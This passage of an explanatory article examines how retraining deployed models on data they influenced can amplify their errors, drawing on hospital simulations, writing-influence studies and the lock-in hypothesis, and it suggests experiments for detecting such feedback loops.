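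A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, did not reveal the problem. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives. In a simple model, updating raised the estimated risks but left patients in roughly the same order, so the AUC stayed stable while false alarms multiplied. A company could miss a similar problem if it tested whether its model ranks good suggestions above bad ones but not how many bad ones it shows.

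The most effective practical remedy was to discard the new records of every patient the model had predicted would die. For a writing or coding assistant, the rough equivalent is to train only on work people did without suggestions, which would mean giving up acceptance data.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined what strengthens the loop, mostly assuming that every false alarm was recorded as a death. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than a simple model when the initial false alarm rate was high, because they could fit more of the false labels. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the hospital kept its original data, but much more if it trained only on recent records. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 correct records from before it used the model and adds 1,000 a year, 180 of them wrong. After the first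 year, 1.6% of all its records are wrong, compared with 18% of the new ones.

Old data helps in this case because it predates the model. But in Hardt's calculation, the old data already included earlier models' output, and keeping that data delayed recovery. Cursor's practice of training on its newest sessions resembles the method that did worst in the 2020 hospital simulations, which updated the model in a single step using only the latest records. But Cursor starts from a model trained mostly in simulated environments and tests each version on a benchmark, neither of which the hospital simulations included.

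Adam and colleagues warn that a deteriorating model can seem to improve if the hospital tests it on labels that the model has already influenced. For a random sample of patients, they suggest recording doctors' opinions just before and just after the doctors see a prediction. They also suggest leaving predictions that prove unreliable out of training.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) estimated a smaller effect for a model in real use, CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. When staff act on a correct warning, treatment can prevent the deterioration. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the data rather than a success, and a retrained model might stop warning about similar patients. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for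 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. Each simulated retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the effects added up over time.

### When people start to write like the suggestions

A model can also relearn its own habits from text that contains no accepted suggestions. If people who see the model's suggestions begin to write in a similar way, a company that collects their writing as fresh human data will collect some of its model's habits with it.

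In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to write two pieces about a short story, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. Participants typed their own answers, and the researchers measured how closely each answer resembled the suggestion for that task. Any two texts about the same story will overlap somewhat, so the researchers used the answers of people who had not seen the suggestion as a baseline.

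Answers written with a suggestion on the screen resembled it more in wording, structure and sentiment than answers written without one. The share of distinct words common to the answer and the suggestion rose from 9.3% to 10.8%, which would be two or three more shared words if each text used 100 different words. Similarity in meaning also rose, but not significantly. Most of the effect came from a task in which people saw a complete answer. When they saw just an outline, their writing moved closer to it only in sentiment. Of the 47 people, 37 said they had used the suggestion, and they mentioned its direction about twice as often as its wording. Welzel and Vincent describe their tests as exploratory, and the change in wording was barely significant.

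An older experiment with suggested replies found a clearer shift. In *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023), 346 employees of two German companies answered twelve work emails in July 2022. Some saw replies suggested by an AI, with an average sentiment of 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1, and their own answers averaged 0.58. Others saw replies written by people, with an average of 0.36, and their answers averaged 0.47. A third group saw the AI's suggestions but had only a few seconds per email, and their answers averaged 0.64.

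Most of these answers were suggestions that people had clicked, so the experiment provides little evidence of how their own writing changed. People accepted 92% of the human-written suggestions and 87% of the AI's. Some participants, like the students who used Clover, typed out a suggestion word for word instead of clicking it, and a company might then collect the model's sentence as an example of human writing.

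Wenker did not retrain a model, but the study's figures give a rough idea of what repeated retraining would do. The AI's suggestions were 0.19 more positive than the human ones, and the resulting answers were 0.11 more positive, so a little under 60% of the difference carried over. If the same relationship held in every round, and each round's answers became the next round's suggestions, the average positivity of the AI's suggestions would rise from 0.55 to 0.58 after one round and eventually level off at about 0.62.

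Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when mutual influence would not level off. In their model, one AI and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person gathers evidence and also consults the AI, whose view is based on everyone else's. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they unknowingly count their own evidence again. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

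(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. With 100 people, both values need to be only slightly above 0.1. This makes collapse look almost inevitable for a product with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. Fact-checking and training that does not depend on people's opinions also work against it.

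### Evidence from real products

No published study appears to show a deployed coding assistant, reply tool or agent reinforcing its own mistakes through users' approval. Tencent's acceptance rate rose over five months of retraining, but better suggestions could explain the increase just as well as self-reinforcement.

The closest evidence from chatbots comes from Qiu and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. After new versions came out, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. A feedback loop between users and models would produce this drop, but so might a new version that attracted different people or tasks. In some cases variety increased over time. They did not measure whether the models made more mistakes.

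A habit that grows from one version of a model to the next can have causes other than user approval. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, beginning with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI attributes this to one of the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour. An incentive that stays in place over several rounds of training could make a habit grow even if users' acceptances played no part.

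A closer parallel is the Zestimate, the property site Zillow's automatic estimate of house prices. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis which found that it amplified pricing errors, particularly when it overestimated. If buyers and sellers rely on an estimate that is too high, the sale price may also be too high and then become data for later estimates. The Zestimate is a deployed product with a similar feedback loop, but it predicts prices rather than learning from whether users accept its suggestions.

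A company that retrains often could check for such a loop by giving every past version of its model the same prompts and counting how often each known mistake or habit appears. In the earlier example, one round of retraining would raise the share of functions with comments from 50% to about 52.2%. The company would need more than 8,000 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small at the usual 5% significance level.

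To find out why a mistake spreads, the company could retrain three copies of a model for several rounds. The first would learn from suggestions that users accepted, the second from the same number of suggestions chosen at random, and the third from the work of randomly selected users who had seen no suggestions. If the mistake spread only in the first copy, users' choices would be the cause. If it spread in the first two copies but not the third, training on the model's own output would be enough to cause it. The company would need outcome checks to count the mistakes.

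Testing whether suggestions change how people write would take longer, because the company would have to withhold suggestions from some users for months and compare their writing with everyone else's. Those users would still read text that colleagues had written with AI, so the comparison would probably underestimate the effect.
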